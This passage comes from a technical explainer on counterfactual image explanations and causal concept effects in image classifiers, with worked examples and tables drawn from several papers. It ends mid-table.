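An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the classifier responds to. In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) call counterfactual images "by nature faithful" to the classifier, much as Goyal, Wu and colleagues did for region swapping. The argument is that the investigator ran the target classifier itself, not an approximation, on both images, and the classifier computes its output from the pixels alone, so the difference between the images must have caused the change of class.

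A flip shows only that the edit as a whole was enough to change the decision for this image. An edit that ages a face may add wrinkles and grey hair, darken the background and leave a faint pattern in the pixels, and the flip doesn't show which of these changes caused it. Nor does it show whether a concept is necessary, which the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) addresses.

Undoing the changes one at a time may not show which ones flipped the decision either. Suppose a positive logit means "old" and a face starts at −2. Wrinkles add 2.5, grey hair adds 2.2 and a darker background adds nothing, which brings the logit to 2.7. Without the wrinkles it is still 0.2, and without the grey hair it is still 0.5. An investigator who undid one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although undoing both makes the face "young" again. Ruling this out requires testing every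 combination of changes, and ten separable changes have 1,024 combinations.

In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues break the change into named edits. Their system compares a picture with a similar one from the other class and lists the edits, such as "remove the car", that would turn the first scene into the second. Since fewer edits might be enough to flip the decision, it applies them one by one and stops at the first flip. They tested it on the stop-or-move street scenes that Jeanneret and colleagues had used for TIME.

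In one scene a car blocked the road, and the system removed it in the first step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024 used here as a classifier, immediately switched from "stop" to "move". DenseNet, a conventional image classifier, switched only at the sixth step, after the edits had also removed a pavement and a building and added a halo. Removing the car may already have moved DenseNet's score most of the way towards "move", so the flip should not be credited to the sixth edit alone.

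In a small survey, people thought the label should change after 2.21 edits on average, while DenseNet changed its label after 5.22. Spanos and colleagues suggest that DenseNet does not use the concepts people use. But participants thought at least four in ten of its edited images looked faulty, so DenseNet may have been responding to damage from the editing. Spanos and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty in another example. If a generator added a blob resembling a bus to a scene, a viewer would conclude that the bus changed the decision, but the classifier may have responded to the altered pixels without recognising a bus.

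Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a flip does not guarantee faithfulness, because a generator with its own encoder can produce an image that crosses the decision boundary without reflecting the features the classifier learned. Their method, Mirror-CFE, therefore starts from the classifier's internal features. It moves them in a straight line across the boundary between two classes, and a trained network turns each point on the line into an image. Misleading flips still occurred when they trained the network with a penalty for departing from the original photograph. The network learned to produce images that looked like the original but that the classifier assigned to the target class. They had to replace the penalty with one that keeps distances between images in proportion to distances between features.

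### Flips that nobody can see

Such images are adversarial examples. They are possible because an image contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them, each between 0 and 1. Take a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that average 0.001 in size. Someone who shifts every number by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the logit, raises it by

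196,608 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 2.

That is enough to raise p(old) from 0.27 to 0.73, yet each shift is less than 3 of the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen, which people would hardly notice. The same method works on neural networks because, for small changes to the image, they behave enough like weighted sums.

In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) note that the usual search for a counterfactual image is mathematically equivalent to an attack meant to make the classifier output a chosen wrong class. They ran the search on an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier assigned the resulting images to the target class with high confidence, although the search had not added any visible feature of that class.

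Their response was to use a robust classifier, which had learned from adversarially altered images with the correct labels. Invisible changes have much less effect on such a classifier, so the search has to put something visible into the picture. They also limited the total change instead of penalising it:

maximise log p(y′) subject to (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

The exponent p controls how the change spreads over the picture. At each step of the search, a pixel value changes in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), where gᵢ is the gradient at that value, unless the change would take the value outside the range from 0 to 1. If one gradient is ten times another, its change is ten times as large with p = 2 and a hundred times as large with p = 1.5. The lower exponent therefore concentrates the edit on the object and leaves more of the background unchanged. With p = 1, the search changed so few pixels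 that it produced blotches of unnatural colour.

Eighteen machine learning researchers, none of whom worked on the method, judged the results for 94 images:

| Share of judgements | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

Even with p = 1.5, more than a third of the judgements found no meaningful feature of the target class. The robust classifier also labelled only 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary classifier of the same design. Someone who needs to explain the ordinary classifier cannot simply replace it with the robust one, and has to check that any finding about the robust classifier also holds for the ordinary one.

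Goldwasser and Hooker leave the classifier as it is and restrict the search. An encoder turns the photograph into a short list of numbers z, from which a generator G can rebuild it. The search then changes only z:

z ← z + η · ∇f(G(z)),

where f is the classifier's score, η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to z. The update repeats until the score reaches its target. For faces they used StyleGAN3, a 2021 successor to the generator in StylEx, whose list has 512 numbers by default. Because every candidate comes out of the generator, the search cannot set pixels one by one.

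On handwritten digits, the classifier misread a 6 as a 0, and the search corrected the decision by lengthening the stroke at the top left. On CelebA, averaging the changes over 100 faces showed that the age classifier associated youth with make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows. Some of the edits to smiles were clear only on close inspection. For some photographs, the generator's reconstruction already had different eyes, hair or facial outline before the search began. In such cases the fair comparison is between the counterfactual image and the unedited reconstruction, because the original photograph also differs in ways the search did not cause.

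Goldwasser and Hooker intended the method to be easy to use and did not compare it with a wide range of others, so their results do not show how often it avoids adversarial flips. Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that a generator cannot prevent all such flips. A classifier's score has accidental bumps and dips even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change is likely to end in one.

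### Checking with a second classifier

To check whether a flip comes from a real change of content or a tiny adversarial change, one can run another classifier on the counterfactual image. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) assumes that adversarial changes work only on the model they were made for, while content changes affect other models too. Its "oracle score" is the share of counterfactual images that both the classifier being explained and a second classifier assign to the target class. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* uses a committee of classifiers trained on the same data for this check.

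Bender and colleagues started the second classifier from different random weights and trained it to imitate the target classifier's outputs, a process called distillation. They reported the share of flips that also occurred in this copy. One test used a smile classifier trained on faces with an added copyright tag that was correlated with smiling. DiME flipped 88.5% of the decisions, but only 12.4% of those flips, or about 11% of all attempts, also occurred in the copy. On the same photographs without the tag, DiME flipped every decision, and 91.0% of the flips also occurred in the copy.

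The paper's own method, SCE, flipped 94.0% of the decisions in the test with the tag, and the check with a distilled copy confirmed all of these flips. However, SCE's search follows the gradients of another distilled copy, which probably gives it an advantage in this check.

The share of confirmed flips can mislead on its own. The copy confirmed all of ACE's flips on Square, but ACE flipped the decision in only 3.4% of attempts. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two figures into a flip rate that counts a flip only if a second model's decision also flips.

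A disagreement between the classifiers is hard to interpret. If only the target classifier flips, the cause may be noise, or it may be an unusual reliance on some feature, which is what the investigator hoped to find. Suppose the target classifier has learned to label images with a copyright tag as "smiling", and the counterfactual image differs from the original only in lacking the tag. A second classifier trained on photographs without tags will give both images the same label. An investigator who discarded flips that the second classifier didn't confirm would lose the best evidence of the flaw.

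Agreement between classifiers is not conclusive either. Two classifiers trained on the same data may share a shortcut, and some adversarial patterns work on several models. For this reason, Bender and colleagues treat their 2026 measure as a necessary but not sufficient test.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a way to repair a classifier by retraining it on its own counterfactual images. An oracle, trained on data without the misleading correlation, labels each image. The procedure adds the image to the training set if the oracle's label differs from the flipped label, and otherwise discards it because there is nothing to correct.

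How to read a disagreement thus depends on what the second model has learned. A distilled copy should inherit the target classifier's shortcuts but not its noise, while an oracle trained on clean data should inherit neither. Using both would narrow down the cause of a flip:

| Distilled copy | Clean-data oracle | Likely cause of the target classifier's flip |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | A real feature of the class, or a pattern that works on all three models |
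| Flips | Does not flip | A shortcut that the target classifier learned |
| Does not flip | Does not flip | Noise, or a shortcut that the copy failed to learn |
| Does not flip | Flips | A real feature that the copy failed to learn |

But training such an oracle requires data without the shortcut, and an investigator who does not yet know what the shortcut is may have no way to collect that data.

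A different check is whether the edit did what it was supposed to do. In the 2026 version of DiDAE, Bender and colleagues move a component of the image to the edge of the range found in real images and see whether the decision changes, whereas before they pushed the component as far as a flip required. They count a "verified flip" only if the decision changes and re-encoding the edited image shows that the component moved in the intended direction.

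They applied this to a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars on railways. A component automatically labeled "tracks" produced 40 verified flips. The image pairs showed that it represented a view straight down a receding track, not rails in general. Retraining against this shortcut raised the classifier's average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This verification confirms that the intended component changed, but other things in the picture may have changed with it.

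### The red ball that turned brown

Even a clean, visible edit to a single object can fit several explanations. Zablocki and colleagues give an example from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. A search changes a red metal ball to brown, and the classifier's answer changes from class A to class B. If the scene contains no other red or brown objects, at least four rules predict this:

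1. A scene with a red object is A, and any other scene is B.
2. A scene with a red metal object is A, and any other scene is B.
3. A scene with a brown object is B, and any other scene is A.
4. A scene with a brown metal object is B, and any other scene is A.

Telling the four rules apart requires an edit for which their predictions differ. Repeating the same edit on a thousand similar scenes would not help, because all four rules would predict a flip every time. The table gives the class each rule predicts after a new edit to the original scene.

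| Edit to the original scene | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the red metal ball brown | B | B | B | B |
| Turn the red metal ball green | B | B | A | A |
| Turn the red metal ball into a red rubber ball | A | B | A | A |
| Keep the ball and add a brown rubber cube | A | A | B | A |

The three new edits are enough to tell the rules apart. Turning the ball green separates the rules about red from those about brown, changing it to rubber separates rule 1 from rule 2, and adding the cube separates rule 3 from rule 4. In each test, the answer would stay A under at least two of the rules, so an edit that doesn't change the decision can be as informative as a flip, even though a search for flips would discard it as a failure.

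In the illustration by Zablocki and colleagues, the classifier had learned to recognise red metal objects, so removing red objects affected its answer, but adding red objects of other materials did not.

### Flips predicted in advance

An edit chosen to separate the rules provides stronger evidence than the one the search found, because the prediction could have been wrong. Suppose an irrelevant edit has a 2% chance of flipping a decision by accident. A single edit named in advance is then unlikely to do so, but if a search tries 100 such edits independently, the chance that at least one flips the decision is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Actual searches follow the gradient instead of drawing edits at random, which makes them even better at finding accidental flips.

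When Boreiko and colleagues searched for images that their robust classifier would label "Granny Smith", an apple variety, the search kept adding marks that looked like text, for example to a photograph of a bell pepper. They then checked the 1,300 training photographs of Granny Smiths and found watermarks in 90, of which 53 came from the picture agency iStockphoto. From this they predicted that the watermark alone would make classifiers label other photographs "Granny Smith".

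To test this, they added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test images. They measured precision, the share of images the classifier labelled "Granny Smith" that really show a Granny Smith apple.

| Classifier | Precision before | Precision after | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier used in the search | 61.1% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 50.4% |
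| Ordinary ResNet50 | 90.3% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 62.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra data | 90.3% | 68.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Precision fell for all three classifiers, including two that were not used in the search, so the robust classifier's gradients alone cannot explain the result. But overall accuracy also fell, which Boreiko and colleagues attribute to lines in the watermark that are typical of other classes, such as bows and safety pins. Some of the mistakes may therefore come from drawing lines across a photograph, regardless of what they spell.

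A matched control edit can separate the effect of the content from the effect of editing the image. It changes the same photographs by the same amount and with the same tool, but leaves out the content that the hypothesis is about. For the watermark, a suitable control would be different words in equally faint lettering, at the same size and in the same place. The investigator chooses both edits, the threshold and the rule for failed images before running the classifier, and uses photographs that were not used in the search.

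Suppose the tested edit flips 60 of 200 photographs and the control flips 20. The difference is 20 percentage points. Since both edits use the same photographs, the investigator can also count how often the two agree (the figures are again invented):

| | Control flips | Control does not flip |
|---|---|---|
| Tested edit flips | 15 | 45 |
| Tested edit does not flip | 5 | 135 |

If the content of the edit made no difference, the 50 photographs where only one edit flipped the decision should split about evenly between the two edits, with an expected count of 25 for the tested edit and a standard deviation of √50/2 ≈ 3.5. The actual count was 45, more than five standard deviations higher. Without the control, the investigator would have attributed all 60 flips to the content, although the decision also flipped on 15 of those photographs when the content was missing.

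"The same amount" can mean the same number of changed pixels, the same average change per pixel or the same area, and edits that match on one measure may differ on another. In Bjøru and colleagues' study of celebrity faces, adding glasses almost never flipped the decision for a young face, so passing a face through their generator rarely changes the decision by itself. Grey hair flipped many more decisions, but it usually covers far more of a portrait than glasses do, and the grey-haired images were of poorer quality. A better control for grey hair would be the same hair in another colour, such as red, changed by the same amount.

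## How is the average treatment effect of a concept estimated?

A count of flips leaves out every change in the classifier's score that stays on one side of the threshold. The average treatment effect of a concept, or causal concept effect (CaCE), includes all of these changes. Goyal and colleagues define it as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here f(I) is the target classifier's output for an image I, such as p(old), and do(C = 1) again means that someone has put the concept into every image.

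The investigator must choose which images to average over. In the 2019 version of their paper, Goyal and colleagues note that the chosen images can differ from those the classifier was trained on. Someone who wants to explain a classifier's mistakes can average over only the misclassified images.

The effect also depends on how researchers add the concept to the image, and Goyal and colleagues made this part of the definition in their 2020 revision. Researchers could, for example, paste the same drawing of glasses onto every portrait, or photograph each person with and without their own glasses. A classifier may respond strongly to the pasted glasses and weakly to the real ones, so "the effect of glasses" has no single value.

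### The estimation procedure

To estimate the effect, an investigator works through seven steps:

1. Choose the images to average over.
2. Determine whether each image shows the concept.
3. Use a generator to make the other version of each image, removing the concept if it is there and adding it if it is not.
4. Run the classifier on both versions.
5. Subtract the score without the concept from the score with it.
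6. Average the differences.
7. Calculate the standard error of the average.

To identify images that show the concept, the investigator can use existing labels, such as CelebA's, or a model that answers questions about pictures, as Zablocki and colleagues do. Wrong labels usually pull the estimate towards zero. If a face with glasses is labelled "no glasses", the investigator will ask the generator to add glasses that are already there, so the two versions and their scores will be nearly identical. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true effect of 0.10 would come out as about 0.09.

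Generators also fail on some images. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes CelebA-CF, a set of celebrity faces edited with prompts such as "turn the woman into a man". Human annotators removed the failed edits. Removing them keeps bad pairs out of the average, but it can also change which people the average covers. Suppose an effect is 0.05 for women and 0.15 for men, so the average over 50 women and 50 men is 0.10. If the generator fails on 40 of the men, the average over the remaining 60 faces is 0.067. The paper reports separate failure rates for women and men, which helps readers notice such a shift.

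### Five pairs of photographs

The scores in this example are invented. Three of the five people wore glasses in the original photograph, and a generator removed the glasses. It added glasses to the other two.

| Face | Original photograph | p(old) with glasses | p(old) without glasses | Difference | Flip at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With glasses | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | no |
| 2 | With glasses | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 | yes |
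| 3 | With glasses | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 | no |
| 4 | Without glasses | 0.90 | 0.88 | +0.02 | no |
| 5 | Without glasses | 0.52 | 0.36 | +0.16 | yes |
| Mean | | 0.614 | 0.514 | +0.10 | 2 in 5 |

The estimated effect is 0.10, meaning that glasses raise p(old) by 10 percentage points on average. If the output were the decision itself (1 for "old", 0 for "young"), the same five pairs would give an effect of 0.40, because glasses change two of the five decisions from "young" to "old". Zablocki and colleagues calculate CaCE from decisions, while Goyal and colleagues use scores, so their figures are not on the same scale.

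The order of subtraction matters. Always subtracting the edited image's score from the original's would give −0.02 for face 4 and −0.16 for face 5, and the average would drop to 0.028 even though glasses raised the score of every face.

The standard error indicates how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of photographs to another. It is

SE = s / √N,

where N is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The five differences deviate from their mean by 0.10, 0, −0.08, −0.08 and 0.06. The squares of these add up to 0.0264, so s = √(0.0264/4) ≈ 0.081 and the standard error is 0.081/√5 ≈ 0.036. With so few pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, from about 0 to 0.20. A hundred pairs with the same spread would reduce the standard error to 0.008.

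Using pairs makes the estimate much more precise. The scores in the table vary widely from face to face, but comparing each face with itself removes most of this variation. If the five scores with glasses and the five without had come from ten different people, the standard error would be 0.15, and an investigator would need about 17 times as many photographs to reduce it to 0.036.

### The conditional difference

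The observed difference, which compares existing photographs with and without the concept and involves no intervention, is also known as the conditional difference:

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0].

For the five faces, the conditional difference has the wrong sign. The original photographs with glasses scored 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, which average 0.55. Those without glasses scored 0.88 and 0.36, which average 0.62. The difference is therefore −0.07, which would suggest that glasses make the classifier rate people as younger.

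The figure combines two things. Among the three people who wore glasses, removing them lowered the score by 0.107 on average, so the effect of glasses in this group is +0.107. But even with their glasses removed, these three people scored only 0.443 on average, which is 0.177 less than the two who never wore any. The two figures add up to the conditional difference:

0.107 − 0.177 = −0.07.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for such differences between groups without editing anything. They compare only images that match in all other relevant concepts, then average over the comparisons. Goyal and colleagues give the formula for this, known as backdoor adjustment:

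E[f(I) | do(C = c)] = Σ E[f(I) | C = c, V = v] · p(v).

V is the set of other concepts, the sum runs over all their combinations v, and p(v) is the share of images with combination v. For the classifier that responds only to wrinkles, comparing wrinkled faces only with other wrinkled faces, and smooth faces only with other smooth faces, gives the correct effect of zero.

The adjustment requires a label for every concept that tends to occur with glasses and also affects the picture. Goyal and colleagues say nobody can guarantee this for natural images, but they expect that adjusting for some concepts is usually better than adjusting for none. The data must also contain enough images of each combination of concepts. If 99% of the horizontal bars in a dataset are red, only ten in a thousand are green.

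### Dec-CaCE and EncDec-CaCE

Goyal and colleagues instead generated the missing images with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has two networks, an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers z and a decoder that turns z back into an image. For each image, the encoder produces a range of plausible values for z, and the VAE samples one at random. In a conditional VAE, both networks also receive labels, here the concept C and the class L. Because the decoder receives the labels separately, z should ideally contain only the remaining information, such as the position and width of a bar.

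They used the VAE in two ways. Dec-CaCE, named after the decoder, works entirely with generated images:

1. Draw z at random and choose a class label.
2. Decode z twice with this class label, once with the concept and once without.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the score without the concept from the score with it.
4. Repeat this for many values of z and average the differences.

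EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image:

1. Encode the image with its own labels to obtain z.
2. Decode z with the same class label but with the concept switched.
3. Run the classifier on the real image and the generated one, and calculate the difference with the correct sign.
4. Repeat this for all the chosen images and average the differences.

Only EncDec-CaCE can measure the effect for a particular photograph or a chosen set, such as the classifier's mistakes. Dec-CaCE averages over images that the VAE generates, which may differ from real ones. However, both images in a Dec-CaCE pair come from the decoder, so blur and other flaws that decoding adds to both will largely cancel out. In EncDec-CaCE, only one image in each pair has been through the VAE, so the difference in scores includes the effect of VAE processing as well as the effect of the concept.

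### Bars and pasted objects

Goyal and colleagues tested both estimators on images made under their control, so they could calculate the ground-truth effect. One dataset, BARS, contains the drawings of red and green bars described earlier, with colour as the concept. Another, COCO-Miniplaces, consists of photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with the same object pasted on at the same size and in the same place. The researchers chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the object did not affect the classifier's output, so the ground-truth effect was zero.

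For each dataset, they varied how often the concept appeared in each class and trained a new classifier each time. The percentages in the table are the shares of horizontal and vertical bars that are red, or of bathrooms and showers that contain the object.

| Dataset | Concept in each class | Ground truth | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
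| BARS | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| BARS | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BARS | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

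The conditional difference was too high in every case. It would be high even for a classifier that identifies orientation perfectly and ignores colour. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, if 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars are red, then 99% of the red bars and 1% of the green bars are horizontal. This classifier's average score for "horizontal" would be 0.99 for red bars and 0.01 for green ones, a difference of 0.98, even though colour has no effect on it. The real classifier had a conditional difference of 1.00 in this setting, and a ground-truth effect of 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.20 at 60% and 40%, and 0.64 at 99% and 50%, close to the 0.21 and 0.69 in the table. On BARS, the conditional difference mostly reflects how often colour and orientation occur together, and shows little about the classifier.

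TCAV was usually even further off. It trains a linear model to separate the classifier's internal activations for images with the concept from those for other images, which gives a direction that represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score. If red and horizontal tend to occur together in the example images, the direction for "red" may also partly represent "horizontal". The TCAV score also doesn't measure how much the class score would rise, so it can be 1.00 even when the effect is very small.

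Dec-CaCE was within 0.05 of the ground truth on BARS and within about 0.06 on COCO-Miniplaces. EncDec-CaCE often gave about half the true effect, and on BARS at 99% and 50% it gave 0.04 instead of 0.39. Someone with only that estimate would have concluded that colour has almost no effect on the classifier. In three of the eight cases, EncDec-CaCE was less accurate than the conditional difference, which uses no intervention, so a poor intervention can give a worse estimate than none.

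Goyal and colleagues do not explain this failure. One possible cause is the comparison of real images with generated ones. Suppose that passing an image through the VAE changes its score by r, even if the concept stays the same. If the true effect is τ, an image with the concept then gives τ − r and an image without it gives τ + r. When a share q of the images has the concept, the average is

τ + (1 − 2q) · r.

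The error cancels if exactly half of the images have the concept. In BARS at 99% and 50%, about 74.5% of the bars are red, so the average is τ − 0.49r. For the error to explain the entire gap between 0.39 and 0.04, r would have to be about 0.71, which is implausibly large on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another possible cause is that z still carries information about the colour of the original bar, so the decoder changes the colour only partly when the label switches. This would also explain why EncDec-CaCE was about half the true effect at 99% and 1%, where half the bars are red and a constant r would cancel out.

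More images would not have solved the problem. With a million bars, the standard error would be tiny, but the estimate would still be close to 0.04. The standard error measures the uncertainty from the choice of images, but not systematic errors in how the generator changes them.

Doubling every EncDec-CaCE estimate would not correct the error, because where the ground truth was not zero, the estimates ranged from about a tenth of it to almost nine tenths. The estimates also depended on the generator and the classifier. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues had reported much better results for COCO-Miniplaces, with EncDec-CaCE giving 0.57 at 99% and 1%, compared with a ground truth of 0.61. For the revision, they used a different kind of VAE, trained on additional photographs, and classifiers with different initial training. EncDec-CaCE then gave 0.35, compared with a ground truth of 0.69.

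The 2019 version also had the VAE generate features from one of the classifier's middle layers, rather than pixels, to make its task easier. The classifier's remaining layers turned these features into a score. At 99% and 1%, this gave estimates of 0.51 with Dec-CaCE and 0.42 with EncDec-CaCE, both further from 0.61 than the estimates from generated pixels.

### Coloured digits

Colored-MNIST contains handwritten digits in different colours, and the classifier has to name the digit. Each digit has a typical colour, and the parameter σ controls how much individual images randomly deviate from it. When σ is small, almost all images of a digit have a similar colour, so colour is a strong clue to the digit.

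This dataset has 13 colours and ten classes, so Goyal and colleagues had to adapt the measure. For the colours, they compared each image's own colour with the others and averaged the results. For the classes, they averaged the absolute changes in probability, because the ten probabilities always sum to 1 and the increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out.

The highest possible effect on this scale is 0.2. If a new colour switches the classifier from complete certainty about one digit to complete certainty about another, two probabilities change by 1 and the other eight stay the same, which gives 2/10. An effect of 0.094 is therefore almost half the maximum, although the same value would be small on BARS.

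At σ = 0.02, the strongest bias tested, the ground-truth effect was 0.094. Dec-CaCE gave 0.097, EncDec-CaCE 0.099 and the conditional difference 0.154. At σ = 0.05, the ground truth was 0.058 and the estimates were 0.061, 0.062 and 0.118. EncDec-CaCE worked well on this dataset, unlike on the other two. Both VAE estimates were too high in all seven settings, by 0.002 to 0.005. This may be because taking absolute values makes random errors in the generated images add to the estimate instead of cancelling out.

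Goyal and colleagues also varied the classifier and the VAE. The most complex classifier, a ResNet with 100 layers, responded more to colour than simpler ones trained on the same digits. A VAE whose encoder used convolutional layers, which are designed for images, gave estimates 8% to 49% closer to the ground truth than a VAE with a simpler encoder. The researchers also used the digits for a positive control and a null control.

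### Blond hair without a ground truth

For the celebrity photographs in CelebA, the classifiers labelled faces as women or men, and the concept was blond hair. No ground-truth effect is available, because nobody has a second photograph of each celebrity in which only the hair colour differs. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared their estimates with those from another generator, StarGAN, a 2018 GAN that can change hair colour realistically.

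| Blond women / blond men | StarGAN | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.642 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.706 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 |

EncDec-CaCE was always within 0.01 of the StarGAN figure, while Dec-CaCE was up to 0.09 higher. The closer agreement may not mean that EncDec-CaCE is more accurate, because Goyal and colleagues calculated both it and the StarGAN figures by comparing real photographs with generated ones, and an error from this comparison could affect both. On BARS and COCO-Miniplaces, EncDec-CaCE was usually too low and Dec-CaCE was closer to the truth. If the same is true of faces, the higher Dec-CaCE figures may be more accurate.

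The two generators may also share a fault. If both were trained on photographs in which blond hair often occurs with make-up, both may add a little make-up when they make hair blond. Their estimates would then agree even though both were wrong.

Goyal and colleagues report no standard errors, which makes small differences hard to interpret. For example, the effect estimated with StarGAN was smaller at 98% and 2% than at 95% and 5%, even though the training data was more biased. Each figure comes from a different classifier, so the reversal may be due to chance in training.

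### Editors since 2025

The VAEs in these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) edited attributes with a text-to-image diffusion model and scored each attribute by the average difference between the classifier's outputs for edited and unedited images. Since 2025, researchers have mostly used general-purpose models that can edit or generate almost any image from a written instruction.

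Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six such editors on celebrity faces: Google's Nano Banana, Flux-Dev and Flux-Kontext-Pro from Black Forest Labs, Alibaba's Qwen-Edit, and Bagel-Edit and SeedEdit 3.0 from ByteDance. Most of them handled hair and accessories such as glasses well but had trouble turning a person's head. They also made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions.

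Written instructions are too imprecise for some concepts. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) extends a text-to-image diffusion model so that it accepts the values of named attributes, as a conditional VAE does. For example, it can change the brain volume in an MRI scan. If a concept is continuous, the investigator has to state which two values the estimate compares, because losing 20% of brain volume will probably have a different effect from losing 5%.

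Some researchers generate separate groups of images instead of editing each one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system proposes an attribute that a classifier may rely on and tests this with generated and edited images. To check its conclusion, it uses the text-to-image model Flux.1-dev to generate one group of images with the attribute and one without, then compares the classifier's average scores on the two groups.

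In this way, Li and colleagues found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers. But comparing separate groups of images is less precise than comparing pairs, because the images differ in many other ways. A text-to-image model asked for a classroom may also add children and desks, so the comparison does not show whether the classifier is responding to the children and desks or to the room itself.

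*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) estimates effects only by removing concepts. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts in a photograph. The segmentation model SAM3 then locates each concept so that it can be erased, and the inpainting model LaMa fills the gap. The individual effect is the drop in the score of the class that the classifier originally predicted. Averaging these effects over many photographs shows which concepts matter most for that class.

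Averaging only over photographs that originally contained the concept gives the average treatment effect on the treated. Of the five people shown with and without glasses, three wore glasses originally. The average effect for those three is 0.107, compared with 0.10 for all five. The two averages can differ much more if a classifier responds to losing a concept but not to gaining it.

Russo and colleagues also report each drop as a percentage of the original score, counting any increase as zero. Suppose removing an object lowers one score from 0.80 to 0.72 and raises another from 0.80 to 0.88. The average change is zero, but the average drop by this measure is 5%. Random changes in the score would therefore make even an irrelevant object appear to have a small effect.

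The size of the erased area also affects the estimate. For one class of birds, removing "parrot" lowered the score far more than removing "beak" or "eye". Erasing the parrot removes the whole bird, including its beak and eyes, so a larger drop is expected whichever parts the classifier relies on. Russo and colleagues nevertheless take the difference as a sign that the classifier does not mainly rely on the beak or the eyes.

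*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits models that answer questions about images, and it avoids comparing real photographs with generated ones. The researchers took 48 photographs of people at work, used Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and two genders, and compared these versions with one another. As with Dec-CaCE, both images in a pair are generated, but here they are based on a real photograph. The same approach would work for glasses if the editor made both the version with them and the version without.

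The ten versions of a photograph are not independent, so the 480 images provide less evidence than 480 different photographs would. For some of their results, Chen and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling photographs together with all their versions. CelebA has a similar problem, because its more than 200,000 images show only about 10,000 people, according to Nair and colleagues. If a standard error is calculated as if 20 photographs of one celebrity were 20 independent cases, it will usually be too small.

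Chen and colleagues also repeated one of their tasks with other editors and found broadly the same differences between groups. This makes it less likely that the differences came from a peculiarity of Nano Banana Pro. They could still come from a fault that all the editors share, and the agreement between StarGAN and the VAE has the same limitation.

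## How should the average treatment effect be read?

If adding glasses raises a classifier's p(old) by 0.10 on average, the change could be 0.10 in every face or 1.00 in one face out of ten. Even if every face changes by 0.10, the effect on decisions depends on where the faces start: every decision flips from "young" to "old" if they all start at 0.45, but none does if they all start at 0.75. To interpret the average, a reader needs to know which output the investigator averaged, over which images, and what value of the concept served as the baseline.

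### Output, images and baseline

The choice of output can even reverse the sign of the effect, as these two invented faces show.

| Face | Logit for "old", without → with glasses | p(old), without → with | Decision, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
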